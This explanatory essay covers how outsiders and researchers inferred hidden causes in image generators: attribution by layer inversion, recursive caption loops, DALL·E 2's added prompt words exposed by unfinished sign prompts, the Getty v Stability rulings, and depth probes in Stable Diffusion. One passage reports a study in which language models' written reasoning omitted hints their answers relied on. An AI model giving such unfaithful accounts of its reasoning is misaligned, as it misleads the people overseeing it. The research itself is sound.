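Someone who has a model's weights can check whether the model could have produced a particular picture. Final-layer inversion works backwards from the picture to the activations that the network's last layer would have needed as input. Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion*, illustrate the idea with a layer that turns four numbers into nine pixels. It multiplies the pattern [0 1; 2 3] by each of the numbers a, b, c and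 d, places the four results so that they overlap, and adds them up. The picture is

[0, a, b; 2a, 3a + 2b + c, 3b + d; 2c, 3c + 2d, 3d].

If a, b, c and d are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the layer outputs [0 0 1; 0 4 6; 4 12 9]. Suppose somebody changes the central pixel from 4 to 4.1. The top row still requires a = 0 and b = 1, and the bottom corners still require c = 2 and d = 3, so the centre would have to be 4. The layer can't have produced the altered picture, even though it looks the same as the original.

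In real networks the last layer usually has more inputs than outputs, so no picture is impossible. One of the networks in the paper turns 262,144 activations into 12,288 colour values, and infinitely many sets of activations would produce the same picture. Laszkiewicz and colleagues therefore look for the activations z that minimise

‖G(z) − o‖² + λ‖z − z̄‖₁,

where G is the last layer, o is the output it must produce, z̄ is the model's average activations and λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is small if z reproduces the picture, and the second if most of the activations have their usual values. A detector then judges whether the result looks normal for this model.

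On small generators of faces and bedrooms, the method's average accuracy was above 97 percent in every case. It could usually distinguish even between networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, with accuracies from 70 to almost 100 percent. It was less impressive at distinguishing Stable Diffusion 2.1 from four other versions, where it scored 91 to 93 percent, about the same as a detector that used only the raw pixels and slightly below an older fingerprinting method.

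A successful match reveals little about how the model composed the picture. In Stable Diffusion, the last layer belongs to the autoencoder, which converts the denoising network's output into pixels after that network has already determined that the doctor is a man. The recovered activations are also only the most typical candidates, so they may not be the ones that produced the picture.

In 2021 Vishal Asnani and colleagues trained a network to estimate details of a generator's architecture, such as its number of layers, from traces in its pictures. They trained it on pictures from about a hundred generators and tested it on generators it had not seen. Such a network learns which traces tend to accompany which designs among known generators, so it may not work for a new design. No such method can detect a duplicated neuron that leaves every picture unchanged.

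### Twelve motifs in a loop

Weak habits become easier to see when a system repeatedly works on its own output. In a *Patterns* study, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture and LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe it. The description became the next prompt, and the cycle repeated for 100 rounds. Their 700 runs, started from 100 varied prompts, settled on 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and urban night scenes. Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* describes a run that began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents. The first picture showed a man in a suit, the 34th a classical library, and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas.

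A simple calculation shows how a loop can magnify a habit. Suppose that in each round a picture without a lighthouse has a probability p of gaining one, and a picture with a lighthouse has a probability q of losing it. In the long run, the share of pictures with a lighthouse is

p / (p + q).

If p is 2 percent and q is 0.5 percent, the share is 80 percent, even though hardly anyone would notice either tendency in a single round. Both probabilities depend on both models. A lighthouse can disappear because LLaVA leaves it out of the description or because Stable Diffusion doesn't draw it, and the final share is the same either way.

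Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with four image generators and four captioning models, and the loops still converged, so convergence isn't peculiar to one pair. The loops also converged with longer prompts and more randomness. However, researchers could attribute the lighthouses to a particular generator only if lighthouses appeared with that generator whatever the captioner, and disappeared when another generator replaced it. According to Digital Camera World's *Researchers let an AI generate thousands of images without human input*, the different generators kept returning to the same 12 themes, which suggests they have something in common.

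Another loop, built by the artist Leon-Etienne Kühr, often settled on "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink", as Kühr writes in *Patterns that Connect*. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 in a loop for 40 rounds from each of 60 photographs and found no common endpoint. One photograph, of a child with a frisbee on a beach, turned into robed figures beneath a cosmic mandala. When the starting photograph showed a toilet, later images tended to show a bathroom without one.

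The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Forty rounds may be too few. Conde and colleagues also compared pictures with similarity scores instead of sorting them into themes, so two quite different lighthouses might not have counted as alike. Their study does show that the generator matters, because switching DALL·E 3 from its "vivid" style to its "natural" style made successive pictures less alike, even with the same captioner.

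The captioner's influence on a single picture seems modest. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images. A classifier identified which model had written a description 99.7 percent of the time. When FLUX.1-schnell drew pictures from the descriptions, a classifier given only the pictures identified the captioner 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The pictures lost most of the captioner's signature, but what remained could still affect where a loop ends up after a hundred rounds.

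Hintze thinks the motifs come largely from the training data, which reflects what people choose to photograph. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, points out that people and machines alike lose details whenever they turn a picture into words or words into a picture. That loss could explain why the prime minister disappeared, but not why red sofas replaced him. Training data could explain the sofas, but nobody can confirm that from the loop alone, without a generator trained on data that excludes such interiors. When the researchers let the loops run for up to 1,000 rounds, some suddenly switched to a different motif after several hundred, so even the endpoint of a run isn't a fixed property of the models.

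Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, found that loops also made the people in the pictures younger and, when the prompts were about emotions, more often female-looking. They write that measuring such a drift doesn't explain it. To look for a mechanism, they used the captioner's internal activations to find which parts of a picture influenced its descriptions. These were sometimes the background or the hair instead of the face or body.

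Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, draw a bolder conclusion from loops. They start with a pair of things, such as a cow and a can of cola, and count how often both are still there. The strength of the connection between A and B is

F(A, B) = (rounds in which both appear) / (all rounds).

A pair of concepts that appears together in nine of 15 rounds, run as three sets of five, scores 0.6. Across 400 pairs, the scores for systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen correlated with one another at about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues take the scores to measure how closely the systems connect the concepts in a "hidden space".

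But a pair can also be lost because one of its objects tends to vanish or change on its own. When OpenAI's system started with a single object, that object had vanished or changed after five rounds in 26 percent of cases. If two objects each survive 74 percent of the time, independently of each other, both will survive in only about 55 percent of runs. The correlations between companies might therefore partly reflect objects that every system tends to lose. A fairer score would compare how often each pair survives with how often each of its objects survives alone.

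### One scene drawn with several tools

A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs, and it can draw by writing a program that produces a picture. Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, a paper from October, noticed that an agent's drawings of the same prompt looked alike even when it used quite different tools. Their explanation is the internal visual language-of-thought hypothesis, according to which the agent has an inner representation z of the scene, with its objects and their relations, and each tool h turns this into a picture:

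I_h = D_h(z).

If this is right, someone could learn about an internal representation by comparing outputs. Zhou and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-6 Astra, without access to its weights. They had it draw 200 prompts with several tools: three that required writing instructions for a flat drawing, a paint program operated with a mouse, and Blender, which renders three-dimensional scenes. To compare layouts, they shrank each picture to 16 × 16 grey squares and calculated the correlation between the squares. They also compared colours, regardless of position.

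| Drawings compared | Layout correlation | Colour similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, same tool (SVG) | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Same prompt, two flat drawing tools | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Same prompt, mouse and another flat tool | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Same prompt, Blender and a flat tool | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Different prompts | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Changing the drawing tool made surprisingly little difference, except with Blender. But the bottom row is a weak baseline, because drawings of different prompts have different subjects. A sunset over the sea usually has a bright sky above darker water, so any agent that had learned from similar pictures might choose much the same layout, even without an inner scene shared across tools. Drawings of the same prompts by other agents would be a better baseline. If Kimi K3's sunsets matched GPT-6 Astra's as well as GPT-6 Astra's matched each other, the similarity would reflect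 common training data or the prompt itself.

In another test, the researchers asked the agent to picture an image on a grid of 128 × 128 pixels and report the colour of one pixel. They did this 16,384 times, each time in a new conversation, and combined the answers. The *Mona Lisa* came out blurred but recognisable, with a light face, dark hair and a dark torso, even though no answer could depend on any other. However, the *Mona Lisa* has the same layout in every reproduction, and the paper's other illustrated subjects, a sunset, a red apple on a white table and a peace sign, also have conventional layouts. The agent could work out each colour from what it knows about the subject without holding a complete picture.

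A third test avoided conventional layouts by letting the agent furnish 30 rooms. It received a list of furniture, chose where to put each piece, drew the view in one direction, then turned to face other walls, returning to some of them. Finally, it drew a floor plan. Even when the researchers deleted each drawing from the conversation, the agent redrew almost exactly the same furniture each time it returned to a wall, and 99 percent of the pieces were on the wall shown in its plan.

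However, the agent kept its earlier reasoning, which the researchers couldn't read. A note such as "bed on the north wall" would explain the consistency as well as an inner picture would. When each view came from a new conversation, with only the furniture list and the history of turns, 24 percent of the pieces matched the plan, below the 31 percent expected by chance. So the agent didn't return to a fixed arrangement for a given list. The hypothesis doesn't require one, since the agent could imagine a new room in each conversation. But separate conversations produced similar pictures of sunsets and not of rooms, as one would expect if the similarity came from convention. The comparison is rough, because placing a bed on the right wall is a stricter test than matching areas of light and dark.

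Zhou and colleagues call their investigation exploratory and acknowledge that it relies on behaviour alone. Comparing several agents on the same prompts might show that GPT-6 Astra has distinctive layouts, which would make its drawings recognisable whatever tool it used. But this would not show whether the layouts came from an inner scene, a written plan that it tends to repeat, or a habit of placing the main subject in the same spot.

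## Hidden causes that people inferred from the images of deployed systems

People who use commercial image generators often notice oddities in the pictures and guess at the cause, such as a gap in the training data, a filter, or a word added to the prompt. Outsiders can rarely check these guesses, but a few attracted enough attention that other people tested them, a company disclosed part of the answer, or a court heard evidence about them.

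### Pictures as charts of a dataset

Eryk Salvaggio, a media researcher, treats every generated picture as an unlabeled chart of the training data. Salvaggio (2023) turned this idea into a method in *How to Read an AI Image*, and an updated version on Salvaggio's site, Cybernetic Forests, sets it out in six steps. The investigator picks a striking picture, describes it plainly and generates more from the same prompt. The investigator then notes what the system draws well, badly or never, and asks which training images would have to be present or missing to explain this. The last two steps are to look at the training data, if they are public, and to return to the original picture.

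The method's clearest success involved StyleGAN, an older model that generates faces without a prompt. Salvaggio noticed that it distorted the faces of Black women more than other faces, and guessed that its training set contained few photographs of Black women. Salvaggio then checked the training set, which is public, and found that Black women appeared in less than 3 percent of its 70,000 photographs and white women in nearly a quarter.

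This confirms the guess about what was in the data. It is weaker evidence that scarcity caused the distortion. If scarcity were the cause, StyleGAN should also distort other equally scarce groups, and a copy trained on a balanced set should draw everyone equally well, but inspecting the dataset doesn't test either prediction.

Salvaggio advises against starting with random pictures, because the aim is to find out why a particular picture caught the eye. Random pictures are used afterwards to check the hypothesis. That order seems sensible, but one of the rules for the check makes a hypothesis hard to refute. Salvaggio writes that pictures that don't fit don't undermine a claim about what is weak in the dataset, since ten good pictures among 2,000 bad ones are still a weak signal. The rule is fair with numbers like these, but Salvaggio often works with nine pictures. If two of the nine don't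 fit, the analyst needs to have decided beforehand how many exceptions would count against the hypothesis.

### Couples who were always a man and a woman

OpenAI's DALL·E 2, released in 2022, was a harder case because its training data were secret. Salvaggio asked it for studio photographs of humans kissing. Every couple in the sample was a man and a woman, only one was multiracial, and the two faces stayed apart as if something were between them. Perhaps the training data contained no same-sex couples kissing, or few kisses of any kind.

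Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect DALL·E 2's training data, so Salvaggio searched LAION, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion. A search for "kissing" returned almost nothing but women kissing women, which Salvaggio attributes to the amount of pornography on the web. If OpenAI's data were similar, DALL·E 2 should have drawn such couples often, so Salvaggio looked for a cause in the system around the model. DALL·E 2 drew two men kissing when asked, but a request for two women kissing produced a warning about explicit content.

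These two requests are the best evidence in the case. They show that the model could draw a same-sex kiss and that OpenAI's filters treated the two kinds of couple differently. But a block on "two women kissing" doesn't explain why "humans kissing" produced no such couples, because that prompt went through. OpenAI would also have had to remove pictures of women kissing from the training data, or discard them after generation. Salvaggio suggests the first, which is possible, but the warning isn't direct evidence of it.

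The absence of male couples may be due to chance. If 10 percent of DALL·E 2's kissing couples had been two men, a set of nine pictures would still have contained no male couples 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

The LAION search is also weaker evidence than it looks. Offert and Phan (2024) point out in *A sign that spells* that the search tool for LAION runs on CLIP. It returns the pictures that CLIP scores as closest to the search words, so the top results could all show women even if most of the kisses in the collection involve a man and a woman. When Salvaggio searched for "photograph of humans kissing", which is much closer to the original prompt, the results were stock photographs of actors in awkward poses. Such photographs could explain the hesitant kisses and, if most of them show a man and a woman, could also explain the missing same-sex couples without any filter.

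OpenAI's own documents support part of the filter explanation. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares models trained on filtered data with models trained on the original data, which no outsider could have done. Without a correction, the models trained on filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) adds that women were over-represented in the sexual images that the filters removed, possibly because the web contains more sexualised pictures of women or because the filter had learned a bias of its own. Such a filter could easily have removed harmless pictures of two women kissing. OpenAI doesn't report whether it did, so filtering is a likely cause of the missing couples and stock photography is a possible one.

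### Words on a sign

In July 2022, DALL·E 2's pictures of people became more varied. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique "applied at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company did not explain how the technique worked. It could have retrained the model, changed how it sampled pictures, or added words to people's prompts. An outsider could not have worked out which by generating more pictures of firefighters, because all three methods would make the pictures more varied.

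*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The model produced images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts.

The trick works because the prompt is an unfinished sentence, so any words the system adds become the text for the sign. If the system adds "black", the model receives "a sign that spells black" and writes the word. If the model had simply learned to draw a wider range of people, nothing in the prompt would lead it to write that word.

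New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. The prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A request for pixel art of a person with a sign produced a woman and the word "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". In each case the text described the person pictured, as one would expect if the same added words had shaped both. Jamie Simon, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated pictures rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt.

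People naturally shared the pictures with legible words, so these examples don't show how often the trick worked. A handful of signs is still enough to show that the system sometimes added words, but not to estimate how often it did.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the inference, telling New Scientist that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. People had inferred the mechanism from the signs, but nobody had worked out the weights. In principle, someone could have done so by collecting several hundred signs and counting the words, provided that the model spelled every word equally well.

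In October 2023, Offert and Phan looked for words that DALL·E 2 had added to their prompt by asking for a lawyer holding a sign that spells, without specifying the text. The sign showed a row of garbled letters that they read as "East Asia". By then OpenAI had introduced DALL·E 3, in which ChatGPT rewrites the whole prompt. When Offert and Phan tried a version of the same prompt on it in December, ChatGPT changed the lawyer to a "young East Asian male lawyer" and the sign to a blank white one. The sign no longer revealed the added words, but ChatGPT displayed the rewritten prompt, so they could read them there.

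The added words came from the system around the model, so discovering them revealed nothing about what DALL·E 2 itself had learned. Offert and Phan write that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". But the discovery did change how to interpret other evidence about DALL·E 2. Anyone who counted the women in its images of firefighters in August 2022 was measuring the combined effect of OpenAI's added words and the model's own associations. In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, Salvaggio (2023) objects to hidden rewriting partly because it stops users from discovering the model's real biases.

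### A secret language for birds

A few weeks before the signs, another inference from text in DALL·E 2's pictures attracted even more attention. Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the gibberish in the images was "not random" and came from a vocabulary the model had developed internally.

In "Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2", Daras and Dimakis had only query access to the model. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and got a picture with meaningless text. They then used parts of this text as prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, so they suggested that the farmers might be talking about birds that interfered with their vegetables. Another phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs and pests. When they joined the bird phrase and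 the bug phrase with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. The text from a picture of two whales talking about food produced seafood.

There are two claims here, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is that certain meaningless phrases tend to produce certain subjects, an association between prompts and pictures that anyone with access to DALL·E 2 could count. The second is about the inside of the model, and holds that it uses the phrases as words, so that the text it draws has a meaning related to the scene.

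Even the claim about associations was poorly supported for most of the phrases. Daras and Dimakis report that the phrase for bugs produced bugs in only about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was much more robust, but in some styles it produced flying insects instead of birds. They also acknowledge that the method often fails and that finding a good phrase takes a lot of experimentation.

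That experimentation makes the successes hard to interpret. Suppose one gibberish phrase in twenty happens to produce a consistent subject. Someone who tries forty phrases will find two on average, whether or not the model has a vocabulary. The researchers also didn't have to name the subject in advance. Birds seemed to fit the farmers' conversation, but bugs, rain, tractors or soup would have fit too. In a stricter test, researchers would fix the phrases and their meanings first, then have people who don't know the meanings label the new pictures. They would do the same with random strings of letters for comparison.

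Other people soon tried the phrases. Benjamin Hilton, a researcher with access to DALL·E 2, could not reliably get the claimed meanings, and found that adding a few words about style, such as "3D render", could completely change the subject of the image. Hilton's best guess was that most of the results were due to chance, although "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks rather like the Latin name of a species.

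The resemblance to Latin may explain the birds. A text encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments. "Apoploe" begins with "apo" and "plo", which also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver families. If these fragments appeared mostly in captions of bird photographs during training, their vectors may end up close to the one for "bird". Daras and Dimakis had made a similar conjecture. They suggested that the encoder, a version of CLIP, happened to place the phrase near "bird", which would not require a language.

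The philosopher Raphaël Millière tested the idea by making up new words from fragments of real words. He combined pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds into "Uccoisegeljaros", and DALL·E 2 drew birds. This is much better evidence than another phrase copied from a picture, because Millière chose the meaning before seeing the result. His test shows that fragments can be enough to produce a subject. Confirming that they are why "Apoploe vesrreaitais" works would require comparing the numbers inside DALL·E 2's own encoder, which OpenAI did not publish.

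Fragments don't explain why that phrase appeared over two farmers. That may have been luck, made more likely by the choice of which bits of text to try. The researchers also had to transcribe the letters from the picture, and they describe their version of the whales' text as "at least something close".

The signs showed that text in DALL·E 2's pictures could still carry information about the prompt. Offert and Phan attribute the garbled "East Asia" to the same practice of cutting words into fragments, but OpenAI had confirmed that its system was adding words like that to prompts. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that the farmers' subtitles meant anything.

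### Watermarks and what a model stores

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, puts a translucent grey banner with its name across every picture on its websites and gives customers a clean copy only after they pay. Some versions of Stable Diffusion generated new pictures with recognisable copies of this banner, or of the one used by Getty's subsidiary iStock.

A Getty watermark in a generated image is strong evidence that the training data included Getty's watermarked previews, because a generator is very unlikely to invent a company's logo and the prompt seldom calls for one. But copies of the previews also circulate on other websites, so the watermark alone doesn't show where the developers got the pictures. It also doesn't show which pictures they used, since a model could learn the mark from any large group of photographs that carry it.

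Getty sued Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, in London. According to Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI*, Stability admitted that it had used at least some of Getty's images in training. That settles the basic question the watermarks had raised. However, Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith made no finding on how many of the copyright works were used in training, because there was too little evidence.

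The court also examined what the watermarks could prove about each version of the model, since the versions had different training data and filters. Getty never showed that the later versions produced even one of its watermarks, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, and some of the watermarked pictures that users had posted could not be linked to a particular version. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) describes experiments in which Getty's lawyers and expert designed prompts to produce watermarks, and Stability accepted that some models could be made to do this. Watermarks produced this way are good evidence about the training data, because a model can't reproduce a logo it has never learned, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary users get watermarks.

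The legibility of the marks also mattered. The judge distinguished clear watermarks from a "splodge" that might or might not be an attempt at one. Two pictures, one of a dreaming figure and one of spaceships, carried marks identical to the iStock trade marks, and a picture of a Japanese temple garden carried a mark similar to Getty's. Only a few pictures from older versions of the model could support the trade mark claim.

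The best-known part of the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, decided on 4 November 2025, concerns copyright and what the model contains. The ruling describes the weights as numbers that training adjusts, and finds that the model "does not store training data". The judge therefore decided that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, a decision quoted in TechnoLlama's commentary *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that the model was infringing because making it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. It did not argue that the model was a copy of its pictures or stored any, and the finding did not result from a dispute between experts over whether someone could extract photographs from the weights.

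So the ruling is compatible with memorisation. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, notes that experts on both sides agreed that a model can reproduce training images in response to certain prompts, most likely because the images occurred many times in the data. OpenAI reported the same cause for DALL·E 2 and removed near-duplicates to prevent such reproduction. The skull networks of Kumar and colleagues could reproduce a picture without containing an image file, though whether the law should call that storage is a separate question.

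In High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a ruling of 16 December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point, calling it a novel question of law with a real prospect of success, and refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. Getty's appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" in the statute. A win for Getty would change what legally counts as a copy, but it would not be new evidence about what the weights contain.

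### How much one picture can prove

A single sign told people more about DALL·E 2 than nine kissing couples did. The reason is that some pictures are almost equally likely under rival explanations, while others are likely under only one. If A and B are the rival causes, then

odds of A after the pictures = odds of A before × (probability of the pictures if A) / (probability of the pictures if B).

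Suppose an investigator initially thinks hidden words are a quarter as likely as retraining, so the odds are 0.25. Suppose also that a demographic term would appear on an unfinished sign in 20 percent of pictures if hidden words were the cause, but in only 0.1 percent if retraining were. One such sign would then multiply the odds by 200, raising them to 50. The percentages are invented, but the true ratio between them must have been large.

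Now suppose the same investigator starts with odds of 0.25 that DALL·E 2 never draws two men in response to "humans kissing", against the alternative that it draws them 10 percent of the time. The probability of seeing no pair of men among nine couples is 1 in the first case and 0.39 in the second, so the odds rise only to about 0.65. Even a hundred couples would not help the investigator choose between a filter and a shortage of training images if both would remove same-sex couples completely. Salvaggio made progress by sending the two direct requests, for which the two explanations predicted different results.

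Proponents of the vocabulary claim compared it with pure chance but had no test that separated a hidden language from an encoder that was sensitive to fragments. Either would explain why "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces birds. With a fragment-sensitive encoder, a phrase put together from pieces of real bird names should work as well, while with a hidden language, text taken from a new picture should reliably match its scene. Millière tried something close to the bird-name test, and the weak results with most of the original phrases count against a reliable match between text and scene.

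OpenAI's statement about added words confirmed an inference that was already well supported. Its statements about filtering made one explanation of the missing couples more plausible but didn't rule out the others, because they didn't cover the particular pictures in question. There was no disclosure about the hidden vocabulary.

### Explanations from the system itself

The revised prompt that DALL·E 3 returns explains part of each picture. If the prompt contains "young East Asian male lawyer", an outsider knows that the description came from ChatGPT and does not need to look in the image model for the cause of those traits.

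OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 shows that a revised prompt can leave out the cause of something in the image. In one test, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist and did not specify her race. When OpenAI called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian as well, but calling him African had no such effect. The cause was an association inside the model, triggered by the word describing the guitarist, and OpenAI found it by changing that word.

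Another hidden cause, in the DALL·E 3 system, left no trace in the text. If a classifier labeled a finished picture too sexual, the system ran the same prompt again with a special flag that steered the denoising away from pictures that would trigger the classifier. Two users could therefore see identical revised prompts even though a filter had shaped only one of the pictures.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Early versions of the rewriter sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things. Before launch, OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well they rewrote prompts. The one it released scored 64.0. Another, with an extra rewriting step, scored 77.1, but OpenAI rejected it as too slow or complicated. Although the scores are meaningful only relative to one another, they show that the rewriter did not always do what OpenAI wanted.

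*Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains what one user presents as DALL·E 3's instructions to ChatGPT for rewriting prompts. They call for a descent and gender for every person, and for variety within each occupation. OpenAI has confirmed the general practice, but the thread doesn't prove the wording. Even if the wording is genuine, knowing the instructions has limited value, because an instruction to vary the gender of doctors doesn't reveal what ChatGPT wrote for a particular doctor, which the revised prompt does show.

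OpenAI's test of the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 suggests that reasoning before drawing affects the pictures on average. This does not establish whether the written reasoning identifies what determined a particular picture. For example, the system might write that it will show a woman doctor to avoid a stereotype, but draw a woman because the user's uploaded photograph shows a hospital ward full of women.

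In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind on language models that answer questions. They added hints about the answers to the questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. These models are old and did not generate images, so the percentages are weak evidence about current image systems. The results do establish that a model can write plausible reasoning that omits something its answer depended on.

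The same test would work for pictures. An investigator could upload photographs of male or female doctors as a reference for the lighting only, count how often the sex of the generated doctor matches the photograph, and check how often the reasoning mentions it. A more direct test is possible if the model lets people edit the reasoning before the drawing starts. Suppose the reasoning includes the phrase "a woman, to avoid a stereotype", and 90 of 100 pictures show a woman. The investigator deletes only that phrase and generates another 100 pictures from the same seeds. The phrase had a large effect if the number of women falls to 20, but something else is leading the model to draw women if the number is still 88.

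## Checking inferences by probing and altering the network

Deleting a phrase from a system's written reasoning can show whether the phrase affected the picture, but most of the computation behind a picture consists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Someone with the model's weights can run a similar test on those numbers. Researchers usually look for a property such as depth in the activations, alter the activations to change that property, and check whether the picture changes to match. Most published work of this kind uses models with public weights, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

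### How a linear probe works

Suppose a network is drawing a doctor at a desk, and has two activations, h₁ and h₂, for each patch of the picture. A researcher wants to know whether they contain the patch's depth, meaning its distance from the viewer. A linear probe estimates the depth with a weighted sum,

estimated depth = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b.

Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b until the estimates are as close as possible to the correct depths. Suppose this gives w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.25 and b = 0.

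| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | Estimated depth | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 4 | 4 | 1 m | 1 m |
| Doctor | 5 | 2 | 2 m | 2 m |
| Wall | 9 | 2 | 4 m | 4 m |
| Lamp (not used in training) | 8 | 4 | 3 m | 3 m |

The two activations together determine the depth, though neither equals it alone. Fitting the first three rows is not evidence that the probe works, because a probe with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three patches, even with made-up depths, so the lamp is the real test. Actual networks have hundreds of activations per patch, which makes accidental fits much easier. Researchers therefore test probes on new pictures, and often train a second probe on a network with random weights to see how well a probe does when the network has learned nothing.

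Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to calculate the depth. Later layers may ignore it. To find out, the researcher can make the smallest change to the doctor's activations that raises the estimate by one metre,

change = (w₁, w₂) / (w₁² + w₂²) = (1.6, −0.8),

and let the network finish the picture. The doctor's activations are now 6.6 and 1.2, and the estimate is 3 metres. If the network uses this information, the doctor should look smaller and further away. If the picture stays the same, the information was there but this part of the network's output didn't depend on it.

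### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ran both tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model trained on captioned pictures without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 after removing distorted pictures, flat drawings and others that didn't suit the test. One existing network estimated the depth in each finished picture, and another outlined the main object. The researchers then trained probes on 246 of the pictures to predict the depth and outlines from Stable Diffusion's activations, and tested the probes on the other 371.

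They measured the overlap between the predicted and actual outlines of the main object, where 1 is a perfect match, and the typical error in the predicted depth.

| Network probed | Overlap, step 5 | Overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

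The probes did far better on the trained network than on the random one, so their success wasn't due only to the large number of activations. The layout also appeared surprisingly early. In one example, the probe found the outline of the main object at the second step. In another, it found the layout of a hotel room by the fifth step, when a person would have seen mostly noise. The ordinary depth network couldn't recover the layout from that half-finished picture until step 11.

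Chen and colleagues then shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction and adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's prediction matched the new outline. With the prompt and starting noise unchanged, the median overlap between the object in the new picture and the shifted outline was 0.69 across 1,855 trials, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. Similar edits to the depth map, made during the first three steps, gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. Edits at later steps did not move the object effectively. In a few hand-prepared examples, adding a second object to the depth map made one appear in the picture, and increasing its depth made it look further away.

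The pictures matched the edits only partly, and the measurements depended on estimates from two other networks. Still, the results are good evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a rough internal map of the scene and used it. Someone with only the finished pictures could have guessed that such a map existed, but couldn't have found out where in the network it was or how early it became settled.

### Wrong shadows and crooked buildings

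The finished pictures can make a generator look much worse at geometry. In a photograph of a straight street, the parallel edges of the buildings converge on a single vanishing point, and the shadows are all consistent with one position of the sun. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, found that generated pictures differ systematically from photographs in both respects.

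The researchers trained three classifiers to tell generated pictures from real ones without seeing any pixels. One received only the lines in the picture, another a map of its perspective, and the third the outlines of objects and their shadows. To make the test harder, the researchers also trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and selected images on which it failed. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rate a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. On one set of indoor scenes where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the line classifier scored 0.82. Across all the tests, the geometric classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. They were trained on generated pictures from only one model, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on pictures from several others, including DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

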